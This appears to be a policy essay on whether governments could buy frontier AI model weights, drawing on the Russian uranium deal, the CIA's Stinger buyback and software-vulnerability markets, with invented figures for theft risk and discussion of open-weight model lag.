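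A settlement in October 1992 allowed unlimited imports of the enrichment part of the warhead fuel. Russia could sell natural uranium only when the market price rose above $13 a pound, and the price stayed well below that for years. Power companies delivered natural uranium to USEC and paid to have it enriched. USEC gave them Russian fuel instead of enriching their uranium, which left it with natural uranium that it didn't need and Russia couldn't sell. The contract required USEC to pay Russia for this uranium only once USEC had used or sold it. A participant interviewed by UxC, a nuclear fuel consultancy, said Russia would have waited until 2013 for about a third of its money. Timbie and the UxC participant both trace the problem to the original contract, though Pavlov and Rybachenkov blame a 1996 US law.

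American officials tried several remedies. They allowed joint sales in which Russian and American producers each supplied half the uranium, but few took place. The 1996 law gave Russia title to the leftover uranium and a quota that would grow from about 4 percent of the US market in 1998 to 37 percent in 2009. In June 1998 three Western companies agreed to buy most of this uranium, but the agreement collapsed within a month. The US government was about to sell USEC to private investors and had given it a large stock of uranium. Prospective bidders learned from USEC's books that it planned to sell this stock. The three buyers expected prices to fall and backed out.

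Russia stopped deliveries for much of 1997 and again from late 1998 into 1999. It was frustrated over the money, and its law against the theft of state assets ruled out exports without a contract for payment. To resolve this, the United States agreed in March 1999 to pay $325 million for two years' worth of leftover uranium, keep a large stockpile off the market for ten years, and let Russia take unsold uranium home. GAO's figures for the first five years follow.

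| Year | Weapons-grade uranium due (tonnes) | Amount diluted (tonnes) | USEC's payments for enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 10 | 6.1 | $92 million |
| 1996 | 12 | 12.0 | $182 million |
| 1997 | 18 | 13.4 | $206 million |
| 1998 | 24 | 19.1 | $300 million |
| 1999 | 30 | 24.3 | $381 million |

The shortfall was about 19 tonnes, enough for more than 700 warheads at 25 kilograms each, the ratio behind the figure of 20,000 warheads. Equipment problems in the first year explain about a fifth of it. Most of the rest stayed in weapons-grade form because of a dispute over natural uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb.

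After its sale in July 1998, USEC had shareholders to satisfy. In 1999 it considered resigning as the government's agent unless it received $200 million, on the ground that falling prices had cut the profit it expected from the deal. Officials interviewed possible replacements, and USEC dropped the demand. GAO later found that the committee overseeing the agreement still had no plan for replacing the company. In the Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* (2001), Neff warned that USEC was endangering the whole agreement by trying to pay Russia far less than the market price. Timbie, however, notes that USEC met its commitments, and suggests that it preferred managing the flow of Russian fuel to competing with another company in that role.

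Outsiders also claimed a share of the proceeds. Ukraine wanted compensation for the uranium in warheads it was sending to Russia for dismantling, and Washington wouldn't let USEC sign the contract until the three countries had settled the matter. The United States advanced Russia $160 million to supply Ukraine with reactor fuel, and Russia repaid the advance in diluted uranium. In January 2000, a Swiss trading company, Noga, went to court in New York and Kentucky to collect an unrelated debt from Russia. It was likely to target USEC's payments, which passed through New York banks, and Russia's natural uranium, which USEC stored in Kentucky. Russia halted shipments in May and resumed them after President Clinton declared a national emergency in June and blocked all claims on these assets.

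### What the monitors could check

Russia had large enrichment plants, so it could have made ordinary reactor fuel and passed it off as diluted warhead uranium. The agreement therefore gave American experts access to the Russian plants. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) found that about a third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 had left Russia before monitoring was in place at the plants concerned. The State and Energy departments said they had deliberately accepted this because they wanted to get the uranium out of Russia while the details were still being negotiated.

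In October 1996 Russia agreed to give the United States better access in return for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. Americans could now watch workers cut up metal weapon parts, and could confirm with portable instruments that the metal was weapons-grade, although Russian technicians had to operate the instruments. The most useful addition was equipment clamped to the outside of the pipes where the plants mixed the two streams of uranium. It measured enrichment and flow continuously, although it was designed to measure flow only to within 20 percent. By mid-1999 Russia had let the Americans install it at one of three plants, two years late. A second plant had it by the time Timbie wrote. The Energy Department also kept a permanent office in Novouralsk with two to four monitors, who could visit the plant there every day. Elsewhere, monitors could visit up to six times a year for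 five days at a time, with 30 working days' notice.

These measures gave good evidence that Russia was diluting weapons-grade uranium. They didn't show where the uranium came from, because Russia never let the monitors into the plants that dismantled warheads. They also didn't show how much Russia had left. The US Energy Information Administration estimated Russia's stock at 1,270 tonnes at the end of 1994, but GAO noted that there was little official information on the subject.

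That remaining stock, enough uranium for tens of thousands of warheads, helped to save the deal in Moscow. Critics there called the terms daylight robbery, and in 1999 nationalists in the Duma, the lower house of parliament, wanted Russia to withdraw, arguing that the sale weakened its defences. Rybachenkov, speaking for the Foreign Ministry, answered that Russia would still have about 700 tonnes, and the Duma rejected withdrawal. The deal was useful for nonproliferation because it reduced the amount that somebody could steal or sell, and because it brought money to a nuclear industry that was struggling to pay its staff.

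The last fuel reached Baltimore on 10 December 2013, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013). Russia had declined to extend the agreement, saying its own nuclear industry needed the rest of the surplus. It also had less reason to sell through USEC, because a 2008 amendment let it supply up to 20 percent of the American market directly from 2014, and by early 2013 it had contracts worth about $6 billion.

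The purchase left the United States dependent on the seller. Over its life the programme met about one-third of American enrichment needs, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013). The Russian fuel contributed to the overcapacity that led USEC to close its enrichment plant in Ohio, and USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. Cheap Russian fuel also discouraged Western companies from building new plants. Russia still supplied about a quarter of the fuel for American reactors when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Western governments left that fuel out of their embargo on Russian energy.

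### Buying back the Stingers

In the 1980s the CIA supplied Afghan rebels with Stingers, shoulder-fired missiles that home in on an aircraft's heat. The rebels used them very effectively against Soviet helicopters. Many of the missiles were still unfired when the Soviet army left in 1989, and the US government feared that terrorists would use them against airliners.

It isn't clear how many missiles were left to buy back. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993) reported that the United States had supplied about 1,000, at a cost of at least $30 million, and that the rebels had fired up to 250. The journalist Steve Coll, in his later history of the CIA in Afghanistan, put the number supplied at 2,000 to 2,500. In January 1992, an Afghan commander quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market*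 thought several hundred unused missiles might be left. American and rebel sources told the same paper that large-scale recovery would have to wait for a government that controlled the countryside, which could take years.

The CIA first hoped to exchange humanitarian supplies or reconstruction materials for the missiles, but the commanders turned these offers down. It then began buying the missiles for cash with Pakistan's help, on a budget of $10 million. That was too little, and in July 1993 the agency asked for another $55 million. Slate gives the total allocation as $65 million, about twice what the missiles had originally cost.

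A Stinger had cost the US government $25,000 to $30,000. In the early 1990s the CIA was paying about $65,000, including the middleman's commission, according to Dawn's *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing*, and the Sioux City Journal reported an offer of $68,000. By July 1993 the black-market price was above $100,000 and others were outbidding the CIA. The Sioux City Journal also cites Pakistani press reports of more than $200,000. When American forces resumed the search after September 2001, they paid $120,000 per missile.

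The CIA's own offers almost certainly drove up the price of the missiles, because the agency had tens of millions of dollars to spend on perhaps several hundred of them. Its standing offer also let owners refuse anything below $65,000 from other buyers. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2001) says the CIA's offers raised the price and achieved nothing else, but it names no source. The Los Angeles Times blamed a bidding war, in which the CIA was only one bidder. Iran was probably another, and the missiles also attracted extremist groups. The CIA's effect on the price can't be separated from that of other buyers, because the reported prices come from different years and markets, and some are second-hand.

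Many of the missiles stayed where they were partly because some commanders didn't want to sell. Money alone doesn't explain it, since $65 million would have bought 650 Stingers at $100,000 each, which is most of the unfired stock on the Los Angeles Times' figures. A Stinger was a status symbol and useful in a civil war, and commanders who held out could expect a higher price as the missiles became scarcer. The CIA also had to persuade each commander separately, whereas Kazakhstan's government could decide for the whole country.

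The CIA published no total for its recoveries. Coll reports that about 600 Stingers were still missing when the Taliban took Kabul in 1996. That was less than half of the missiles supplied, by his figures, but some of the others had been fired and some had reached Iran, so the difference doesn't show how many the CIA bought back. Dawn, citing an unnamed party to the deals, reported that 26 were recovered after September 2001 and more than 200 were still missing. In 2005, when the Afghan government was collecting Stingers, an analyst told RFE/RL that even the CIA probably didn't know how many still worked, because their batteries would have decayed.

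Even a complete recovery would have left terrorists with alternatives. Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism expert at RAND, told the Los Angeles Times that the Irish Republican Army already had at least a dozen similar Soviet missiles from Libya, and several other countries were making or developing missiles of the same kind. He still supported the programme, calling the cost "a small price" compared with the threat to civil aviation. That is reasonable, since nobody could fire a recovered Stinger at an airliner and the Afghans couldn't make another. The buyback reduced the danger gradually and at a rising price, and the CIA had no way to know when it had finished.

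### Government title, private plants

American companies had produced the uranium and plutonium for the wartime bombs under contract, in plants that the government owned. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a new civilian agency, title to all fissile material in the United States, including any produced later. The AEC could let a company or university possess the material but not own it. The AEC also became the sole owner of the plants that made the material, except for research facilities too small to yield enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Uranium ore could remain in private hands, but its owners needed a licence to transfer it once it had been mined.

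The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 entitled owners to just compensation for fissile material the government took. The Atomic Energy Commission set the amount, and an owner who thought it too low could accept part of the money and sue for more. This cost the government little because hardly anyone else owned fissile material in 1946. Inventions cost it more. The Act cancelled private patents on making fissile material and on using it in weapons, again with compensation, and in 1953 the government paid $300,000 for its use of a method of slowing neutrons that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had patented in the 1930s. Congress took ownership of fissile material before there was a private industry to object, whereas frontier AI weights already belong to companies that paid to produce them.

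In 1954 Congress let companies build and own nuclear reactors under licence, but the government kept title to the fuel, so companies leased it. A company paid the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) an annual charge of 4 percent of the fuel's value, which rose to 4.75 percent in 1961, and paid separately for any uranium it used up or lost. The AEC also owned the plutonium that formed in the fuel as the reactor ran, and paid the company a set price for it. Leasing spared companies from buying expensive fuel outright, but it also meant that the government's investment in fuel would grow with every new power station.

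The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act of August 1964 ended the government monopoly by allowing companies to own enriched uranium and plutonium. From 1969, companies could also pay the AEC to enrich their own uranium. The AEC was to stop leasing out power-reactor fuel by mid-1973. Companies still needed a licence to possess the material, and the AEC could still inspect it. The government had decided that it did not need to own the material as long as it controlled who held it and how.

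### The missing uranium at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) ran a uranium-processing plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, while government ownership of enriched uranium was still the rule. In 1965 an inventory showed that about 93 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were missing. The company searched the plant and its waste site but didn't find most of it, and then paid the Atomic Energy Commission $834,000. At 30 kilograms per bomb, the upper figure implied by Defense Secretary Perry's estimate for the Kazakh stock, the missing uranium was enough for three bombs.

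Title to the uranium only helped the AEC get its money back. The payment reflected the uranium's commodity value, which is far less than the damage a bomb made from it could do. Until then, the AEC had relied heavily on this kind of financial liability to make companies careful, and the losses helped persuade it to tighten its rules.

Investigators still disagree about what happened to the uranium. The FBI investigated NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, between 1965 and 1980 on suspicion that the uranium had gone to Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Shapiro was a committed Zionist with business interests and senior contacts in Israel. In September 1968 four Israeli intelligence agents visited the plant, including Rafi Eitan, who later ran the American spy Jonathan Pollard. In 1976 the CIA told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the AEC's successors, that it believed Israel had the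 uranium. President Carter's national security staff reviewed the CIA's case and found it "persuasive, though not conclusive".

Shapiro denied the accusation, and prosecutors never charged anyone. The Israeli agents' visit came three years after the shortage was discovered, so it is weak evidence about the original loss. The journalist Seymour Hersh concluded in 1991 that the uranium had ended up in the town's air and water and in the plant's ducts, tubes and floors. The best support for this view is that another 90 kilograms or so went missing between 1974 and 1976, after Babcock & Wilcox had bought the plant and Shapiro had left. Investigators traced more than half of that loss to previously unrecorded causes, such as contaminated clothing, residues in equipment and uranium embedded in the floor. The plant could evidently lose large amounts of uranium without theft, but this doesn't rule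 out theft in the 1960s.

Sixty years after the inventory, nobody can say for certain whether three bombs' worth of government uranium was stolen or washed down the drain. Congressional auditors concluded that the agencies might have solved the case if they had worked together promptly. Energy Department records put the plant's losses at 269 kilograms before 1968 and 76 kilograms afterwards, the largest losses at any American commercial site. In 2009 a senator asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to clear Shapiro. The commission replied that it had found no specific evidence of diversion but couldn't rule it out. The inventory did at least reveal that something was wrong, whereas a count of the government's property wouldn't reveal that someone had copied a weights file, because the original would still be there.

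### Three smaller deals

The United States also arranged several smaller removals modeled on the one in Kazakhstan. In most of them, both the seller and the payer were governments, but the terms varied a good deal.

| Seller | Item | Payer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moldova, 1997 | 21 MiG-29 fighter aircraft, 14 of them a version able to carry nuclear weapons, and about 500 air-to-air missiles | US Defense Department, reportedly about $40 million plus aid | American transport planes took the aircraft to Ohio |
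| Georgia, 1998 | About 5 kg of highly enriched uranium, some of it in used fuel, from a research reactor near Tbilisi | United States, for the removal | The uranium went to Dounreay in Scotland |
| Serbia, 2002 | 48 kg of unused reactor fuel, enriched to 80 percent, from the Vinca Institute near Belgrade | US government for the removal, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative $5 million for clean-up | The fuel went to Russia for dilution |

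The United States bought the Moldovan aircraft mainly to keep them from Iran, which had shown interest in them. Iran already had some MiG-29s from the Soviet Union, so the purchase limited the size of its fleet without denying it the technology. The deal also let the US Air Force take apart and study one of Russia's best fighters.

The difficulty in Georgia was finding a country to take the uranium. Talks with Russia failed, and Britain eventually agreed to accept it. The institute at Vinca worried most about a pond of corroding used fuel, which was a radiation hazard but less attractive to a bomb-maker than the unused fuel. The US government lacked the authority to pay for the cleanup, so a private foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, provided the money, and the institute gave up the unused fuel. The used fuel stayed at Vinca until 2010.

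## Can a purchase remove something that can be copied?

Flying Kazakhstan's uranium to Tennessee took it away from the seller, but a developer that sells its model weights still has them until it deletes them. A computer moves a file by copying it elsewhere and then deleting the original, and it can stop before the deletion. Supplying a copy costs the developer almost nothing, so a government that pays for exclusivity is paying mainly for deletion, which happens on the seller's own machines.

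### How many places could a thief try?

Each additional, separately guarded site that holds the weights gives thieves another chance to steal them. The figures in this example are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights to thieves in a given year, across all its sites, and a state vault has a 2 percent chance. If the government buys a copy, the chance that neither the developer nor the vault loses the weights is 0.90 × 0.98, or 88.2 percent, so the risk of theft rises from 10 to 11.8 percent. An exclusive purchase leaves only the vault and cuts the risk to 2 percent. Custody in place adds no new site and improves security at the existing ones. The table lists its risk as 5 percent, based on a guess that weights in daily use are harder to protect than weights in a vault.

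| Arrangement | Where a thief could find the weights | Risk in one year | Risk in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purchase | Developer's sites | 10% | 3.5% |
| Purchase of a copy | Developer's sites and the vault | 11.8% | 4.1% |
| Custody in place | Developer's sites, under government security | 5% | 1.7% |
| Exclusive purchase | The vault | 2% | 0.7% |

The last column assumes that the risk is the same every month. Another developer may publish an equivalent model within four months, and a thief gains little by stealing what anyone can download. In that case the exclusive purchase prevents about 2.8 percentage points of risk instead of 8. The benefit of buying uranium has no such time limit if the seller's neighbours can't make their own. Over ten years, the same yearly figures give a 65 percent chance of theft from the original site and 18 percent from the vault, a difference of 47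 points.

The four months also start when the model appears, not when the government signs a contract. Project Sapphire took ten months after the Pentagon accepted the job. If the parties needed three months to negotiate and complete a sale of weights, only one month would remain, and the purchase would prevent about 0.7 points.

Multiplying the two chances assumes that the thefts are independent, meaning that a break-in at one site doesn't change the chance of a break-in at the other. In practice the sites would share weaknesses. Both might run the same software, or the same engineers might have access to both. If every attack that breached the vault also breached the developer's systems, the total risk would stay at 10 percent. If the two thefts never happened in the same year, it would be 12 percent. The total risk of theft after the government buys a copy is therefore between 10 and 12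 percent, however the two sites are connected.

The result is more sensitive to the assumption that the purchase leaves each site's risk unchanged. Foreign intelligence services would learn from news of a purchase which model to target. If this attention raised the vault's risk to 5 percent, buying a copy would bring the total risk to 14.5 percent, while an exclusive purchase would still halve the original risk.

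### What the seller would have to delete

Developers regularly save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they don't lose months of work in a crash. The last of these may be almost as capable as the finished model. Backup systems copy the checkpoints and the finished weights to other buildings, partly so that no single accident can destroy every copy.

A model in public use also exists as many copies running at once. At sixteen chips per copy, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could run about 600 copies of a one-trillion-weight model. These copies disappear when the chips lose power, but the copies on the disks they were loaded from remain. Cloud companies that offer the model, customers who run it on their own premises and outside researchers who test it may also have copies.

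Modified versions are harder to list. A compressed version stores each weight with fewer bits, which can shrink the file to half or a quarter of its size with a modest loss of quality. A fine-tuned version keeps nearly all of the original's abilities, so it is as useful to a thief as an exact copy. The contract would have to cover all of these, including any that staff made for a single experiment and forgot.

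Distillation makes it hard to say where the list should end. Developers train small, cheap models on the outputs of their largest one, and use older models to write training material for newer ones. Covering every model derived from the original might take in most of what the company sells, but excluding them would leave some of the dangerous ability in circulation. The list should also include the developer's stored logs of questions and answers, since the developer could use them to train an imitation. The contract can't cover models that rivals have already distilled, because the seller doesn't have them.

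### How far anyone could check

An inspector can confirm that a particular copy is gone by watching a machine shred the drive. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik proposed a method for small devices that erases the copy without destroying the hardware. The inspector fills the device's whole memory with random data and makes the device prove that it holds all the data, which leaves no room for anything else. The inspector has to know the true size of the memory, and the test covers only devices that the owner presents.

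The British government encountered this limit in July 2013. Technicians from GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, watched Guardian staff use angle grinders and drills to destroy computers that had held Edward Snowden's leaked files. The newspaper had told officials that there were copies abroad, and it kept reporting from New York.

When regulators order a company to delete a model, they rely largely on its word. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models trained on users' pictures and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. The threat of a perjury charge gives executives a reason to search carefully, but they may still miss a copy they have forgotten.

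Encryption would help more if the developer used it from the start. When every stored copy is encrypted with the same key, destroying the key makes them all unreadable, including backups that nobody remembers. The inspector then has to account for a short key in a few secure devices instead of terabytes on thousands of disks. This fails if anyone has saved an unencrypted copy or exported the key. A government that might later want to buy the weights exclusively would therefore benefit from requiring such encryption now.

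Inspectors could also search for undeclared copies by their hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that is the same for identical files. This would find forgotten backups but miss a copy that someone had encrypted or changed by a single weight. Inspectors could instead look for the hardware that a hidden copy would need to serve many users. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological hurdle to periodic inspections of data centres. These could reveal a large secret operation, but not a copy stored on a drive elsewhere.

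A missed copy can cancel the whole benefit of an exclusive purchase. In the invented example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the seller has overlooked an unguarded backup, and a 20 percent chance that thieves would get such a backup within a year. The total risk after the exclusive purchase is then 11.8 percent, the same as for buying a copy and higher than for doing nothing.

Weights would be more like uranium if they could run only on particular chips, because a thief would then have to steal the hardware too. Barnett and colleagues propose restricting models in this way, but they put the idea in their lowest class of technical readiness, which is for measures without a working prototype.

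### What the staff would still know

Even if every copy of the weights were deleted, the developer could train the model again. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can reveal one in conversation. The paper identifies 44 ways for an outsider to obtain insights. The experts consulted for it thought that human spying and weaknesses in a company's staffing and procedures were highly feasible routes for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states.

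The seller's own staff could rebuild the model without stealing the weights. They would already know which data worked, which experiments had failed and how to keep a long training run stable, so a second attempt should be quicker. It should also be cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power language models need to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

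Hardware has also improved. Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If both trends continued, the computing cost of matching a given model would halve every six months. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $63 million in two years and $16 million in three. These figures leave out salaries and data, and the trends may not hold for the newest models. Still, the number of companies that could afford the run would grow every year.

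Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvements let the richest developers build a better model for the same money. A government that bought the year's most dangerous model would therefore probably face a more dangerous one the next year, quite possibly from the same seller. It would have to keep buying or forbid the seller to train anything comparable.

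A ban on retraining would bind the company more easily than its staff, who could take their knowledge to a competitor. Barnett and colleagues treat securing weights, securing algorithmic secrets and tracking key researchers as separate measures. The tracking would cover researchers' locations and affiliations, which few employees would accept as a condition of their employer's sale. Neither the ban nor the tracking could prevent outsiders from having the same idea. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, secretly worked out a method of encryption that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discovered independently four years later.

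### Buying secrets that others can find

Governments already buy copyable information when they buy undisclosed software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the maker doesn't know about. Police and intelligence agencies use them to break into phones and computers. The seller gives the buyer a description of the flaw, usually with a program that exploits it, and can't unlearn either. A dishonest seller could sell the same flaw again, and the second buyer might use it in a way that exposed it.

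Buyers of software flaws protect themselves partly through the terms of payment. Perlroth and Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2013 that some sellers received a royalty for each month their flaw stayed undiscovered. A government buying weights could likewise pay monthly for as long as no copy surfaced, which would give the seller a reason to track down its old backups. A sale isn't automatically exclusive, though. Emails stolen from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that in 2013 it paid a Russian researcher $45,000 in three instalments for a flaw in Adobe Flash, on terms that let him sell it to others.

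Payment terms don't stop other people from finding the same flaw independently. Two 2017 studies measured how often this happens. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart, of RAND, studied about 200 exploits from a private group and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile in a year. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,000 flaws, mainly in web browsers and the Android phone system, and found that between 15 and 20 percent had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The samples probably explain part of the difference. Many bug hunters search the same popular programs with similar tools, while a private group has reason to keep flaws it expects to last.

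Rediscovery is probably more common now that AI models can search for flaws. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days in July 2026, probably because of AI tools, although nobody had confirmed the cause.

Even if the chance of rediscovery is 20 percent a year, the buyer of a software flaw has an 80 percent chance that nobody else will have found it after twelve months. The buyer of a frontier model could expect an equivalent to be public well before then. The buyer of a flaw can also report it to the software's maker, whose patch protects every device that installs it, no matter how many people know about the flaw. No comparable fix exists for a leaked model.

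### How soon an equivalent model appears

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones roughly indicates how long exclusivity would last. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 in its collection of measurements, *Open-weight models*. In May 2026 it found that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year. That was equivalent to 8 points on its index of general capability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The invented example uses the four-month average.

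The lag may be longer for dangerous abilities. The latest estimate for hacking, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, that summer. It matched a closed model from four months earlier on short, narrow cyber tasks, and one from seven months earlier on longer attacks against simulated networks. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. With a lag of seven months, the exclusive purchase in the example prevents 4.8 percentage points of risk instead of 2.8.

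Even these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. It also notes that the private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that run open models for them may run them badly. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* (2026) reports that the gap narrowed again in November, when Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. One specialised test doesn't show that the models are equivalent, and a government worried about cyberattacks would learn little from it.

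Some developers are trying to keep dangerous abilities out of the models they publish. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, which was better than its predecessor but below the 90.5 percent scored by a version trained without the restriction. Nobody outside the company has verified these results. China has also proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Moonshot published the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so users with enough chips could try to train the missing skills back in.

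### Kimi K3 and the part played by distillation

An exclusive purchase could lengthen the lag if open-weight developers depend on distilling closed models, because outsiders cannot query a model kept in a vault. The extent of that dependence became a political dispute in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses two methods Moonshot developed, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals. Independent rankings placed it between first and third, depending on the test, although Moonshot said it trailed the best closed models.

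Within days, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale, covert distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Uren reports that Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance, and that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought its effect was overstated and diminishing as training methods changed. Ball's view deserves some weight because he works for one of the companies with most to gain from the accusation. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers complained that the government had shown no evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

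A joint British and American evaluation then found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, though ahead of GLM-5.2. It used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Kimi K3 couldn't manage the hardest levels. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if American companies' filters had blocked most hacking questions, leaving Moonshot with few useful answers to copy. But a developer that relied on its own methods and cared less about hacking could produce a model with the same gap, so the result doesn't settle the dispute.

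If Ball and Lambert are right, withdrawing an American model from sale would slow its Chinese competitors only a little. If Kratsios is right, it might slow them considerably, but the government would have to withdraw every comparable American model, since a distiller can switch to another company's service. Either way, withdrawal would not remove models that distillers have already trained and published.

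Withdrawal might also send customers to those models. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions without a supervised alternative push demand towards foreign providers, smuggled chips and unmonitored private use. He writes about limits on open-weight models, and his evidence comes largely from chip controls, including the case of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The argument applies at least as well to closed models, whose customers would lose a service they pay for.

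### Would a few months help defenders?

A supporter of purchases could accept all this and still argue that a delay of a few months is worth the money, because defenders can use it to repair software before attackers have the same tools. Pilz and colleagues argue more generally that the biggest developers reach a dangerous ability first and can use it to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing this in 2026 through Glasswing and Daybreak, programmes that gave leading security firms and researchers access to advanced cyber models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare.

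But defenders would get most of that time without a purchase. Unless someone steals, sells or releases the weights, the lag is just as long whether the developer or the government holds them. In the invented example, the chance of a theft during the four months is 3.5 percent without the purchase and 0.7 percent with it. On average, the exclusive purchase gives defenders 1.7 extra days. Even if the developer had a 50 percent yearly chance of losing the weights, the average gain would be about 13 days. If a thief could do irreparable harm in the first week, the chance of preventing the theft altogether matters more than the average gain.

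A purchase gains much more time if the developer was about to publish the weights, since defenders would otherwise have had no delay. How much more depends on how soon another developer publishes a comparably dangerous model. In November 2026, Moonshot and the French company Mistral released the weights of new flagship models in the same week. A government that had paid one of them to withhold its weights would have gained very little time if the other's model was equally dangerous.

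Defenders also need access to a model as good as the attackers'. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, it first tried closed frontier models, but their safeguards rejected the malicious code it had to submit. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. A government that bought a model and locked it away would deprive defenders of it too, unless it ran an access programme.

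Some repairs also reach users too late. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received the update. The attacks worked against six releases and needed only one click from the victim. A rush of AI-assisted repairs could therefore show attackers which flaws to exploit, unless software makers also shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

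Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more hopeful, and says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Both could be right about different defenders. A large technology company can use four months well, while a hospital with old equipment and a small IT staff may still be running the vulnerable software after that time.

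Defenders may be able to do less with the time in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that biology may favour attackers so heavily that even a better model can't provide an adequate defence. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, and that usually takes longer than any lag measured so far.

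## How does the deal change when the holder is a company?

Kazakhstan's president could agree to sell the Ulba uranium, and once Russia chose not to interfere, nobody else was likely to stop him. Most frontier models belong to companies, which answer to shareholders and creditors and depend on their models for income.

| | Kazakhstan in 1994 | A frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who can agree to sell | The president | The board, sometimes the shareholders, and often the home government |
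| What the seller wants | Aid and good relations with Washington | Revenue, a lead over rivals, and perhaps limits on how the buyer uses the model |
| What the item is to the seller | Unused surplus that is expensive to guard | Its main product, and a tool for building the next one |
| Whether it can make another | No | Yes, if it keeps its staff, data and chips |
| Who else has a claim | Russia, which didn't press it | Investors, lenders, cloud hosts and customers |
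| How long the deal can stay secret | About fourteen months | A few days, for an important deal by a listed company, unless the government classifies it |

### What a company would be giving up

The board of an American company can usually sell a copy of the company's technology on its own authority. Under Delaware law, which applies to many large American companies, shareholders must also vote if the company sells all or substantially all of its assets. An exclusive sale of a developer's main model might require such a vote, but the sale of a copy almost certainly wouldn't.

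Anthropic's position is unusually well documented because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies it as a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. They could therefore accept a modest price for the sake of safety with less fear of a lawsuit. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, so a government seeking the company's consent might need to persuade only a few people.

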